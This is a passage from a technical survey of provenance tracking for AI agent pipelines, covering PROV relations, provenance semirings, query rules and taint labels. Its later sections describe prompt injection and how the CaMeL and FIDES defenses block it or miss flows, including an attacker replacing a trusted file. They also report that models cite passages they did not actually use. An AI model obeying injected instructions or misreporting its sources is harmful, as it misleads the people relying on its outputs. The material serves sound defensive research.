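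Developers have started to add such fields. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording an access policy alongside the chain of delegation. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, store a coding agent's steps as PROV statements with extra fields for policies. In their example, a shell command has the status "blocked", the identifier of a network policy and the decision "deny". They also log who approved or denied risky actions. In the laboratory, fields like these could show whether agent B had permission to use w1. Aryan and Ekaputra report median query times of 13 to 31 milliseconds on small graphs, but they have not yet measured how accurately the answers reconstruct what happened.

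Two programs can also use the same PROV term differently. Aryan and Ekaputra's system links each step to the one before it with wasInformedBy to record their order. Under De Nies's rules, this link implies that the earlier step generated something the later one used. A program that applied those rules to their example would conclude that the blocked command had used some output of the test run before it, although nobody observed it doing so.

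### Nine relations for agents

PROV's "used" is too weak for the laboratory's purposes, and its "derived" has no test. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, gives a test for each of its nine relations. The table compares each one with the nearest PROV relation.

| Relation | What it asserts | Nearest PROV relation | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | used | Log |
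| Generate | A step produced an item | wasGeneratedBy | Log |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | wasDerivedFrom | Compare the contents, or rely on the agent's own report |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Revision, a kind of derivation | Log, if the storage keeps versions; otherwise match successive items |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | wasStartedBy or wasInformedBy | Log, if the software starts steps in response to events; otherwise replay |
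| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without some item or earlier step | used or wasInformedBy, both weaker | Replay with the item or step removed or changed |
| Support | One item's content justifies a claim or a step | None | Judgement |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be right | None | Judgement |
| Invalidate | Newer and sufficiently authoritative evidence makes an item unusable as grounds for anything | wasInvalidatedBy, usually with a different meaning | Judgement |

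A log can show that agent A used the note n1, but showing that e1 depended on n1 takes something like a rerun without it. A trigger is what makes e1 happen at all. If the arrival of f1 starts agent A, then f1 triggered e1, while n1 at most changed how the step went. Something that only speeds up or delays a step does not trigger it.

To test for Support, someone reads only the two contents, without considering the run, and decides whether one justifies the other. The entry for S7 in q1 supports "S7 passes", and would do so even if agent B had never read it. If agent B cites the web page w1, the citation doesn't make w1 support anything. Wang and colleagues add that people must decide beforehand how much justification is enough, or others won't be able to reproduce their judgements.

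Plain PROV can express Use, Generate and Derive directly. Wang and colleagues list Derive among the relations that keep PROV's meaning, but they make it transitive, which W3C's group declined to do. If the chemist had kept the sample's name and measured S7 again, Wang and colleagues' version would link r2 to n1, even though n1 contributed nothing to r2.

PROV handles Trigger and Invalidate better than their comparison suggests. wasStartedBy is a closer match for Trigger than wasInformedBy, the relation they chose, because it names an entity that set an activity off. The laboratory could use it to record that the arrival of c1 started the manager's review. They also treat PROV's invalidation as the end of an entity's existence, whereas their own Invalidate keeps the record and marks it as unusable. But W3C's examples of invalidation include a special offer that expires while the voucher still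 exists. The laboratory could likewise define an entity for "n1 as the calibration in force" and invalidate that, while keeping the note on file. A valid record could then not show that calibration being used after its invalidation, though results computed earlier would remain unmarked.

PROV can store Depend-on, Support and Contradict only as extensions to the standard, and storing these links is easier than establishing that they hold. Wang and colleagues want every link to record whether software logged it, someone inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest of the three. An agent may cite a document it didn't use, and its stated reasons are only more text that the model produced. Even the finding that an agent caused an outcome is an inference, because a log can show that the agent wrote a message but not that the outcome would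 have been different without it.

They also define a way to extract a smaller graph that contains only evidence. The extraction drops links such as Use and Depend-on, and adds a "support candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim. For the laboratory, this would produce eight candidates for c1, the same eight entities that the backward query returned. An expert could then judge each candidate, but a Support link connects one item to one claim, so the results still wouldn't show whether c1 needs both readings or only one.

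Wang and colleagues considered two more relations, Authorized-by and Responsible-for, but left them out because the 71 works they reviewed express permission and delegation only indirectly. They still regard both as candidates for inclusion.

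## Provenance as algebra: semirings and their limits

PROV has no way to record that either reading would have been enough for S7 to pass. Provenance semirings record this by using one operation for inputs that a result needs together and another for inputs that can replace each other. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced them and showed that several database calculations, including counting duplicate rows, finding witnesses and querying uncertain data, are the same calculation with different labels on the rows.

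### Labels that follow the data

A commutative semiring is a set of labels with an addition, a multiplication and two special labels, 0 and 1. For any labels a, b and c:

```
a + b = b + a                  a·b = b·a
(a + b) + c = a + (b + c)      (a·b)·c = a·(b·c)
a + 0 = a                      a·1 = a
a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c          a·0 = 0
```

These are ordinary rules of arithmetic, without subtraction or division. The whole numbers from 0 upwards form a commutative semiring, as do "true" and "false", with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication.

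In an annotated relation, every row of a database table has a label, and the label 0 means that the row is absent. A query that combines rows also combines their labels:

- A join pairs rows from two tables and multiplies their labels, because the paired row needs both.
- A union puts two tables together and adds the labels of identical rows, because either copy is enough.
- A projection drops columns. If several rows become identical, it merges them and adds their labels.
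- A filter keeps the labels of the rows that pass its test and gives the other rows 0.

The laboratory could write step e3 like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT sample
FROM readings, limits
WHERE value > threshold
```

Let each stored row have its own name as its label. The join pairs each reading with the limit, which gives a row (S7, 4.8, 4.0) with the label r2·t1 and a row (S7, 4.6, 4.0) with the label r3·t1. Both pass the filter. The projection then drops the numbers and merges the two copies of S7, so the label of S7 in the result is

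q1 = r2·t1 + r3·t1

An expression like this is a provenance polynomial. This one means "r2 with t1, or r3 with t1", and its two terms are the two witnesses.

The stricter rule, which requires two readings above the limit, has the same PROV statements but a different polynomial. Its query would join the table of readings to itself, giving S7 the label r2·r3·t1.

The laboratory can now put values in place of the row names, depending on what it wants to know.

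| Question | Values | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In how many ways did the query produce S7? | 1 for every row | Ordinary + and × | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 |
| How much confidence does the best way deserve? | r2 = 0.6, r3 = 0.9, t1 = 1 | Maximum and × | max(0.6, 0.9) = 0.9 |
| Does S7 stay if the laboratory throws out r2? | r2 = 0, the other names unchanged | Those of polynomials | 0·t1 + r3·t1 = r3·t1, so it stays |

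If r3 came from the same faulty calibration, the laboratory would also set r3 to 0, which would make the label 0 and remove S7. Under the stricter rule, setting r2 to 0 is enough to remove S7.

The confidence of 0.9 is not the probability that S7 should pass. If the readings are independent and right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96. In the laboratory, a shared calibration would make them dependent.

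The polynomial also shows only how removing rows changes the result. If the chemist corrects r2 from 4.8 to 3.9, the polynomial can't give the new result because it doesn't contain the comparison with 4.0. The laboratory has to treat the correction as removing r2 and adding a new row, and run the query on the new row.

### Why polynomials are the most general labels

Polynomials with row names as variables and non-negative integers as coefficients form a commutative semiring, written N[X], where X is the set of names. If each name is given a value from any commutative semiring K, substituting those values into the polynomials gives a homomorphism from N[X] to K, a map that preserves 0, 1, addition and multiplication. It is the only homomorphism that agrees with the chosen values.

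A query only adds and multiplies labels, so it makes no difference whether the substitution comes before or after the query. If h is the homomorphism, Q the query and D the labelled database, then

h(Q(D)) = Q(h(D))

The laboratory can therefore run e3 once, store the polynomial, and answer later questions about counts, confidence or deletions without running e3 again.

N[X] is the most general choice because two expressions give the same polynomial only when they are equal under the semiring laws. The older kinds of provenance can be derived from it by discarding detail. In the travel website example, San Francisco would have the polynomial b² + b·c, where b is the BayTours agency row and c is its cable car tour. Why-provenance drops the exponent, and lineage keeps only the set {b, c}.

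The laws also determine which rewritings of a query preserve its provenance. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) pairs eight rules for rewriting queries with eight semiring laws. For example, with labelled tables, joining a table to the union of two others is the same as joining it to each and then taking the union exactly when a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. Rewriting e3 by these rules leaves q1 unchanged. Other rewritings can keep the same samples but change the polynomial. For instance, taking the union of the result with itself doubles every coefficient.

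ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database system, puts this into practice (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025). It gives each stored row a random identifier and rewrites each query to also compute identifiers for the results. A result's identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the operation and its input identifiers, so the same query on the same data always produces the same identifiers. ProvSQL stores these operations as a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications, and evaluates it in whichever semiring the user chooses. In the paper's benchmarks, queries took roughly two to three times as long with ProvSQL. If a query uses SQL that ProvSQL doesn't support, the user gets an error message and no provenance, which seems the right choice for a record that people may later rely on.

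### Subtraction

Suppose the laboratory wants the samples in q1 that have no complaint against them, and the complaints table has a row k1 for S7. Inserting k1 has to remove S7 from the result, but with addition and multiplication alone, inserting a row can never remove anything.

The usual repair is subtraction cut off at zero, written ∸. It uses an ordering in which x is at most y if adding some label to x gives y. Then a ∸ b is the smallest c for which a is at most b + c. For whole numbers this is a − b, or 0 if b is larger. For truth values it is "a and not b".

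The query produced S7 in two ways, and one complaint is subtracted. Under bag semantics, where duplicates count, 2 ∸ 1 = 1 and S7 stays in the result. Under set semantics, where a row is either present or absent, "true and not true" is false and S7 is removed. Without subtraction, converting counts to truth values before or after the query gives the same result. With subtraction, the order matters, because converting afterwards turns the leftover count of 1 into "true", while converting first gives "false".

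Polynomials have the same trouble. Their cut-off subtraction works term by term, and k1 matches neither term of q1:

(r2·t1 + r3·t1) ∸ k1 = r2·t1 + r3·t1

The complaint has disappeared, so setting every row to 1 gives 2, although counting directly gives 1. Software can avoid this by leaving the subtraction as a symbol until someone chooses a semiring. The stored expression then no longer simplifies to a polynomial, and whoever evaluates it must first decide what subtraction should mean.

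Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen asked whether a better definition could avoid the choice. They added five laws for subtraction to the eight semiring laws, all of which hold for both sets and bags. Four of the new laws allow only the cut-off subtraction. The fifth is

a·(b ∸ c) = a·b ∸ a·c

and it fails in some useful semirings, so no definition can satisfy all thirteen laws everywhere.

Security labels are one case. Addition picks the less restrictive of two labels and multiplication the more restrictive. "Secret" ∸ "top secret" is "secret", and multiplying that by "top secret" gives "top secret". Multiplying both labels by "top secret" first gives "top secret" ∸ "top secret", which is 0. So one version of a query would return a top secret row, and another version that should be equivalent would return no row. The paper fixes this case by labeling each row with the full set of clearances that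 may see it and using ordinary set difference, which satisfies all thirteen laws but takes more space.

The paper also listed N[X] and why-provenance among the semirings that satisfy the fifth law. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, checked the common semirings with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and found that neither satisfies it. For polynomials in N[X], if a = x + 1, b = x and c = 1, then a·(b ∸ c) = x² + x, but a·b ∸ a·c = (x² + x) ∸ (x + 1) = x². So N[X], which provides the most general labels for queries without subtraction, breaks a law that people would expect to hold when subtraction is added.

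SQL can compute a difference in more than one way. EXCEPT ALL subtracts counts, while NOT IN drops every copy of a row that appears in the second table. ProvSQL follows NOT IN because provenance for EXCEPT ALL would be intractable to compute. So in ProvSQL, one complaint would remove S7 no matter how many readings supported it.

### Totals and averages

Suppose e3 reported the highest reading for each sample. For S7 that is 4.8, or 4.6 if the laboratory throws out r2. A label on the row can't express this change in value. Suppose a result row has the value 4.6 and a polynomial p as its label. When both readings are present, the row must be absent, so p must evaluate to 0. When only r3 is present, the row must appear, so p must be non-zero. But bringing r2 back can't change p from non-zero to 0.

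*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) uses this argument to prove that labels on rows are not enough for maximums, minimums or sums. If the labels allowed negation, the result could have a separate row for each possible answer, but a sum over n rows can have 2ⁿ different answers.

They put the labels inside the values instead. The highest reading becomes

r2⊗4.8 max r3⊗4.6

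where r2⊗4.8 stands for "4.8, if r2 is present". Setting r2 to 0 leaves 4.6. A sum works the same way. r2⊗4.8 + r3⊗4.6 is 9.4 if each row is present once and 14.2 if r2 is present twice. The expression needs only one part per row, and substitution before or after the query gives the same answer again.

Sums, however, need labels that record how many times a value occurs. One law for ⊗ is (k + k′)⊗m = k⊗m + k′⊗m. With truth values as labels, "true or true" is "true", so the law makes true⊗4.8 equal to true⊗4.8 + true⊗4.8, which is true⊗9.6. The sums 4.8 and 9.6 become indistinguishable. Maximums don't have this problem, since the maximum of 4.8 and 4.8 is 4.8.

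Comparisons are harder to handle. Whether a total is above some limit depends on which rows are present, and this is unknown while the rows are only names. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen leave the whole comparison in the label as a symbol. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues give it a value. Their method finds every non-empty subset of the rows in a group for which the comparison holds. For each subset, it multiplies together the labels of the subset's rows and 1 ∸ (the sum of the labels of the group's other rows), then adds up the results.

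Suppose the laboratory passed a sample only if the mean of its readings was above 4.75. With both readings the mean is 4.7, which fails. With r3 alone it is 4.6, which also fails. With r2 alone it is 4.8, which passes. The label is therefore

r2·(1 ∸ r3)

S7 currently fails but would pass if the laboratory threw out r3. Because withdrawing a bad reading can turn a failure into a pass, a search for everything that depended on the reading would miss such cases if it covered only samples that had passed.

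The difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with every row. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues prove that for polynomials, even deciding whether such a label is nonzero is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Some common tests are much easier. For example, "at least two readings" takes polynomial time in any semiring where 1 + a = 1 for every label a.

### Recursion

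A query is recursive if it uses its own results. "Find everything that depends on n1, through any number of steps" is an example. Recursion is harmless as long as the links never form a loop. But suppose the laboratory and a client keep copies of the same table, and each imports rows from the other. Let r be the label of the original entry for S7, and let u and v be the labels of the imports into the laboratory's copy and the client's copy. The labels a and b of S7 in the two copies then satisfy

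a = r + b·u and b = a·v

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = r + a·u·v, and repeating the substitution gives

a = r + r·u·v + r·(u·v)² + …

A polynomial has only finitely many terms, so Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen extended their labels to formal power series, which can have infinitely many. The number of ways to derive S7 is then infinite, which is correct but of little use to the laboratory.

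In practice it helps to use an absorptive semiring, in which 1 + a = 1 for every a. Then r + r·u·v = r·(1 + u·v) = r, and every later term disappears in the same way. A derivation adds nothing if it needs everything a shorter one needs and more. Truth values are absorptive, and so is confidence, because the maximum of 1 and any smaller number is 1. Counting is not, since 1 + 1 = 2. With an absorptive semiring, the laboratory could still find out whether S7 survives the loss of a row, but not how many times the entry had gone round the loop. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) extends the absorptive approach to fixed-point logic, a formal language built around recursive definitions.

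Even a finite polynomial can be too long to store. Suppose a result passed through 20 stages, and at each stage either of two rows would have been enough. Written out in full, the polynomial has 2²⁰ terms, more than a million. A circuit that keeps it factored needs only 20 additions and 19 multiplications. This solves the storage problem, but a list of all the witnesses would still have more than a million entries, and computing probabilities from a circuit can also be slow.

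### Steps that run no query

No such repair extends the algebra to e1, e2 or e4. In q1, the row r2 is only a name, and nothing in the polynomial connects it to r1, to the instrument file f1 or to the calibration note n1, because no query produced r2.

The laboratory could make the connection by replacing r2 with f1·n1. The label would then become f1·n1·t1 + r3·t1, and setting n1 to 0 would leave r3·t1. But using the product assumes that the reading needed both the file and the note, which nobody has established.

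Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2012) tried to narrow the gap between database and workflow provenance in *Putting Lipstick on Pig*. Workflow records usually treat each program as a black box whose every output depends on every input. Their system, Lipstick, can trace dependencies inside a program, but only if it is written in Pig Latin, a language for processing large data sets. Pig Latin's operations are close enough to database queries for Lipstick to derive labels from the code. Calls to outside functions remain black boxes.

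Lipstick's example is a set of car dealers bidding for a customer. Each dealer's program looks up the cars on the lot, its recent sales and the customer's earlier requests, and an outside function computes the bid. Another program picks the lowest bid. Lipstick can show which cars on the lot went into a bid, though not how the outside function weighed them. It also stores each program's state, the data kept between runs, so a bid can depend on a request from an earlier run. A user can zoom out until a program is a single box, zoom in again, or delete a car from the graph to find what no longer has support.

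In the assay pipeline, Lipstick's approach would open up e3 and leave agent B closed. Treating c1 as dependent on everything B read gives

c1 = (r2·t1 + r3·t1)·w1

This is right about r2. If q1 contains only sample names, removing r2 doesn't change it, so B would have received the same input. It may be wrong about the web page w1, because setting w1 to 0 removes c1 even if B ignored the page.

Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues exclude workflows with unbounded loops because the calculation might never end. They allow loops with a fixed limit because they can write out each pass as a separate step. The same approach could work for the record of an agent's finished run.

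Many AI agents also have a memory, a store of facts that they read and update across sessions. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) applies semirings to conflicts between new and stored facts. In Wang's example, the memory lists penicillin as Alice's medication and a later entry says amoxicillin. Systems settle such conflicts by rules such as keeping the latest entry or the one with more evidence, and the rejected entry may become impossible to recover. TOKI keeps the rejected entry in a separate audit row, whose label is the sum of both entries' labels.

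If the laboratory's table worked this way, replacing 4.2 with 4.8 would leave an audit row with the label r1 + r2. In a query result, the plus sign means that either input would have been enough, but in TOKI's audit row it joins two contradictory entries. A sum that stays non-zero after a deletion therefore does not show whether the winning entry still stands.

Wang also compares semirings by how much they let an auditor recover. Suppose the log is gone and an auditor with only the polynomial wants to remove one of two identical entries. If the polynomial contains x², removing one copy gives x. Truth values and polynomials that allow no exponent above 1 don't record repeats, so the auditor can't work out what remains.

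Often a language model chooses which fact takes precedence, and repeating the call may produce a different choice. If it picks the new fact with probability 0.9, two independent calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. TOKI therefore logs the verdict with the facts, prompt, model and settings behind it, and any later replay reads the log. Wang proves that a system without such a log, or an equivalent store of verdicts, can contradict itself on replay. None of the deployed systems in Wang's audit had either. The log makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

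### Rules for queries that agents write

So far the polynomial has been a record to consult after a query has run. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, use it to stop a query from producing a result it shouldn't. They are concerned that AI agents increasingly write SQL themselves, and a query can be correct and still break a rule. Access controls don't catch this if the agent is allowed to read all the data but combines them in a way the rule forbids.

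In Summers and Wu's running example, an agent prepares a tax return. It copies receipts into a table of expenses and uses a prediction function to estimate what share of each was for business. Under US tax law, no more than 50% of a meal counts as a business expense, so one rule requires any query that reads receipts and writes expenses to give meals a business share of at most 50%. When the agent tries to insert a meal with a higher share, the database leaves the row out. Another rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt with the same identifier, which blocks purchases the agent made up.

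The laboratory could use the same language to require readings from two different instruments:

```
SOURCE Readings SINK Passed
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Readings.instrument) >= 2
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

SOURCE names the table the data come from, and SINK names the table the query writes to. If r2 and r3 came from the same instrument, the count would be 1 and S7 would not enter the table of passed samples. A rule like this would have protected the laboratory against a single bad calibration, provided the instrument column was correct.

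Such rules have to give the same verdict however the database runs the query. For e3, one plan might produce r2·t1 + r3·t1 and another (r2 + r3)·t1. These are algebraically equal, but the first contains four row references and the second three, so a rule that counted them would depend on the plan. Summers and Wu therefore define their rules over the bag of monomials, which is the list of terms after multiplying out, with any repeats kept. Here both plans give the list r2·t1, r3·t1. A rule treats this list as a small table and can count, sum or take the maximum over it.

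Building the list for every result would slow queries down badly. Passant, the program that enforces the rules, usually avoids it by rewriting the query. It attaches to each source row only what the rule needs, such as the name of the instrument, and combines these values as the query joins and groups the rows. Then it tests the outcome and drops the extra column. For the laboratory's rule, the rewritten e3 would in effect be:

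```
SELECT sample
FROM readings, limits
WHERE value > threshold
GROUP BY sample
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT instrument) >= 2
```

This relies on the same property that makes polynomials general. Substituting before the query gives the same answer as substituting afterwards, so Passant can substitute first and never build the polynomial. In most of Summers and Wu's tests, the rewriting added almost nothing to the running time. But the laboratory is left without a polynomial. When the calibration turns out to be wrong months later, Passant will have enforced the rule, but the laboratory will need a separate provenance record to trace which results were affected.

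Rules can also call a language model, for example to decide whether a messy description on a receipt refers to a meal. That makes them easier to write but brings the model's mistakes back into the check. When Summers and Wu had GPT-5.2 and Passant judge 1,000 database updates against a fixed set of allowed changes, neither made an error, and Passant was about a hundred times faster. On rules that simple, Passant's advantages over the model are speed and a guarantee.

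The guarantee covers only monotonic queries, where adding input rows can never remove a result. Summers and Wu leave out difference and recursion, and cite Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen's finding that no single treatment of difference suits every use. The guarantee would not cover the laboratory's search for samples without complaints.

It also covers only one query at a time. Agent B might read "S7" from q1 into its context window and then send a second query that writes "S7" into the table of passed samples as plain text. The database would have no record of where that text came from. A rule that marks the readings table as a required source would reject the row, and B would have to copy the sample directly from the readings in a single query. A rule without that requirement would not apply, because the second query never reads the table.

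## Lineage through a language model call

Steps e1 and e4 are model calls, so neither a PROV graph nor a polynomial shows which of their inputs mattered. The simplest rule is to assume that all of them did.

### Treating the whole context as the source

Software can apply this rule with taint labels, which are marks on data that pass to whatever a program computes from the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme. Labels run from less to more restrictive, and an operation called a join, written ⊔, combines two of them. The join of a trusted label and an untrusted label is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join of two such labels is the set of people in both. If the chemist and the manager may read one file, and the manager and a client may read another,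 only the manager may read a text made from both.

The label of a model's output is the join of the labels of everything in its prompt:

label(r1) = label(instructions) ⊔ label(f1) ⊔ label(n1)

For lineage, the laboratory could use sets of source names as labels, with union as the join. Row r1 would get the label {f1, n1}. A file missing from that label can't have affected the output of that call, because the model never received it, but a file on the label may have had no effect.

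This rule becomes less useful as the conversation grows, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose agent A handles 200 samples in one conversation, reading one note and writing one row for each. The first row's label lists one note, the second row's lists two, and the last row's lists all 200. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 links between notes and rows, although each row needed only one note. If the first note turns out to be wrong, the laboratory has to recheck every row.

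Security researchers who trace attacks through operating-system logs call this problem dependency explosion. A browser may run for weeks and read thousands of files, so each file it writes appears to depend on all of them. One remedy is to split a long run into short units of work. Agents can do the same by starting a new conversation for each sample, which would cut the 20,100 links to 200. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this into a small programming language for agents. Its "fork" command copies the conversation, runs one step in the copy and then discards the copy, so the main conversation never picks up that step's labels.

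### Tracking labels outside the model

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep most data away from the model that makes the decisions. They are designed to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read. Because their defense involves tracking where data came from, they also produce lineage.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

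1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a document, the interpreter passes the document to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable.
4. Each variable has labels for where its value came from and who may read it.
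5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Hidden instructions in a document can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but they can't reach the planning model.

In the laboratory, the plan for e1 might be:

```
signal = ask_reader("Raw signal for S7?", read("f1"))
factor = ask_reader("Calibration factor?", read("n1"))
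write_row("S7", signal * factor)
```

The interpreter can record that the signal came from f1, the factor from n1 and the product from both. Matching values in ordinary logs would miss the link to n1. But the plan could have sent the quarantined model a single question, "What is the concentration of S7?", with both files attached. The answer would have both labels whether or not the note affected it. So CaMeL can't trace lineage in more detail than the steps in its plan allow.

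Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can also miss a dependency, because it updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose the plan sets a status to "valid" and changes it to "expired" if n1 gives an expiry date that has passed. If the date is still in the future, the status stays "valid" and gets no label from n1, although a different note would have changed it. The researchers also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the text count as trusted. And when a plan fails and CaMeL tries again, the new attempt starts without labels, although it depends on error messages from the previous one. The researchers' own language has a computer-checked proof that its labels don't miss flows of this kind.

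FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the main model choose each action after seeing earlier results. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool or query a quarantined model about the contents. It can also read the variable directly, but then the whole conversation takes on the variable's label.

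This could settle whether the web page w1 affected c1. If FIDES keeps w1 in a variable and agent B never opens it, B writes c1 without having seen the page. B might still need to know whether the page reports a recall of the instrument. The quarantined model could then be limited to answering yes or no, and its answer would be labeled as coming from an untrusted source but containing at most one bit of information. Costa and colleagues include such limits in their design but did not use them in their tests.

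The FIDES guarantee covers direct flows of data. If the sequence of steps stays fixed, changing secret data cannot change what the agent writes to public places. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the choice of steps, and the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. The authors think a stronger guarantee would block too many useful actions. This gap means that in the laboratory, if B reads something and decides to write nothing, the decision may leave no labelled data behind.

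### What label tracking costs

Costa and colleagues measured how much their policies hindered agents on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The policies blocked important actions that untrusted data could have influenced. The table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no blocking | Ordinary agent, blocking | FIDES, no blocking | FIDES, blocking |
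|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 65% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 64% | 48% |

With blocking, the spread of labels limits the ordinary agent, since one untrusted email is enough to stop many later actions. FIDES did better in three of the four settings. In the tests with attacks, blocking stopped every real injection. Without blocking, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES.

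A laboratory that wants only lineage could keep the labels and turn off the blocking, but it would still lose some task performance, because GPT-4o often got confused by the variables. Stronger models seem to cope better. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini the same kinds of task and assumed that a person would approve any blocked action the task needed. FIDES then completed about as many tasks as an ordinary agent and needed fewer approvals. With o3-mini, FIDES needed about 19 approvals in its successful tasks, compared with about 48 for an ordinary agent that asked before every important action.

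Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. Without policy checks, it completed 67% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with either model. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points. Banking tasks are also hard for CaMeL. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of them, compared with 5% of the office tasks, require the agent to choose its actions from what it reads, such as paying a bill described in a file.

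Both groups recover some of the lost tasks through endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' system a person endorses the data, and in Garby and colleagues' system the agent's program can do it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But endorsement removes the label that showed where the data came from, so the laboratory would need to record each endorsement separately.

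A trusted label doesn't make data correct, either. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. In those two, the user had asked it to make whatever payment a certain file specified. The agent followed the user's instructions and read the right file, but the attacker had replaced its contents. In the laboratory, the technician is also a proper source for the calibration n1, so a policy based on trust would have let the wrong factor through.

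### Asking the model for its sources

Asking the model which parts of its context it used takes much less computation. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested this on questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical research. They numbered the sentences of each document and asked the model which ones had contributed to its answer. Then they asked the original question again with only those sentences. GPT-4o mini gave an equivalent answer in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%.

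These are 2024 models. More recent work measures a related skill, whether models attach sources to their claims at all. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back each clinical claim with an exact quotation, which a program can look up in the source. Most of the larger models did this well, but three lightweight ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, left more than 40% of their claims without a quotation. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added a summary with no quotations. An exact quotation shows that the sentence is in the source, but the model could have found it after deciding on the answer.

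*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests that possibility by separating claims that came from the supplied passages from claims that came from the model's memory of its training data. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 187 of the 199 claims from memory (94%) had a citation, compared with 95% of claims from the passages. So the presence of a citation is almost no evidence that the model used the passages. When a claim did come from the passages, the citation pointed to a passage containing the right value in 86% to 99.5% of cases. Much larger models may behave differently.

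This could happen at e1. If the instrument is common, agent A's model may have seen its usual calibration factor in training. It could use the remembered factor and cite n1, which contains the same number. The citation would be correct in that n1 supports the figure, but A would not have got the figure from n1. More generally, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, explains that different runs can leave identical support links, so those links can't be used to reconstruct what the agent did.

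*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the model's internal computation used the cited document. It argues that nobody can establish this from inputs and outputs alone, so it examines the internals of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It identifies components that affect whether the model adds a citation, and tests whether changing them can add missing citations or suppress false ones. This method requires a model whose internals are open to inspection.

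A written explanation has the same weakness as a citation, but it gives the laboratory a specific claim to test, such as "I multiplied the signal by the factor in n1".

### Running the call again

The laboratory can test whether r1 depended on n1 by removing the note from the prompt and repeating the call. If the prompt has many parts, testing each one separately gets expensive. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the number of runs by removing random groups of sentences. For each group, it measures how likely the model still is to produce the original response. It then fits a simple formula:

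score of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was removed. The score is the logit of the response's probability p, or log(p/(1 − p)) (*AttriBoT*, 2024). The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. Lasso, the fitting method, sets most weights to zero, which makes sense if only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) needs less computation because it learns once how to predict the effect of removing a source, using the model's internal attention values, and can then score new examples without fitting a new formula for each.

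These weights are estimates, and a sum can't represent cases where either of two sources would have been enough. If two notes contain the same factor, removing one may not change the answer, but removing both does. The sentences with the highest weights may also fail to reproduce the answer on their own.

Lin and colleagues therefore look for a passage that passes that test. Let T be the text, Q the question and A the model's answer. A selection of sentences P from T is a verifiable provenance if the same model, given only P and Q, returns an answer equivalent to A. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller selection from P gives an equivalent answer. Their program, BLIP, finds minimal provenances without access to the model's internals.

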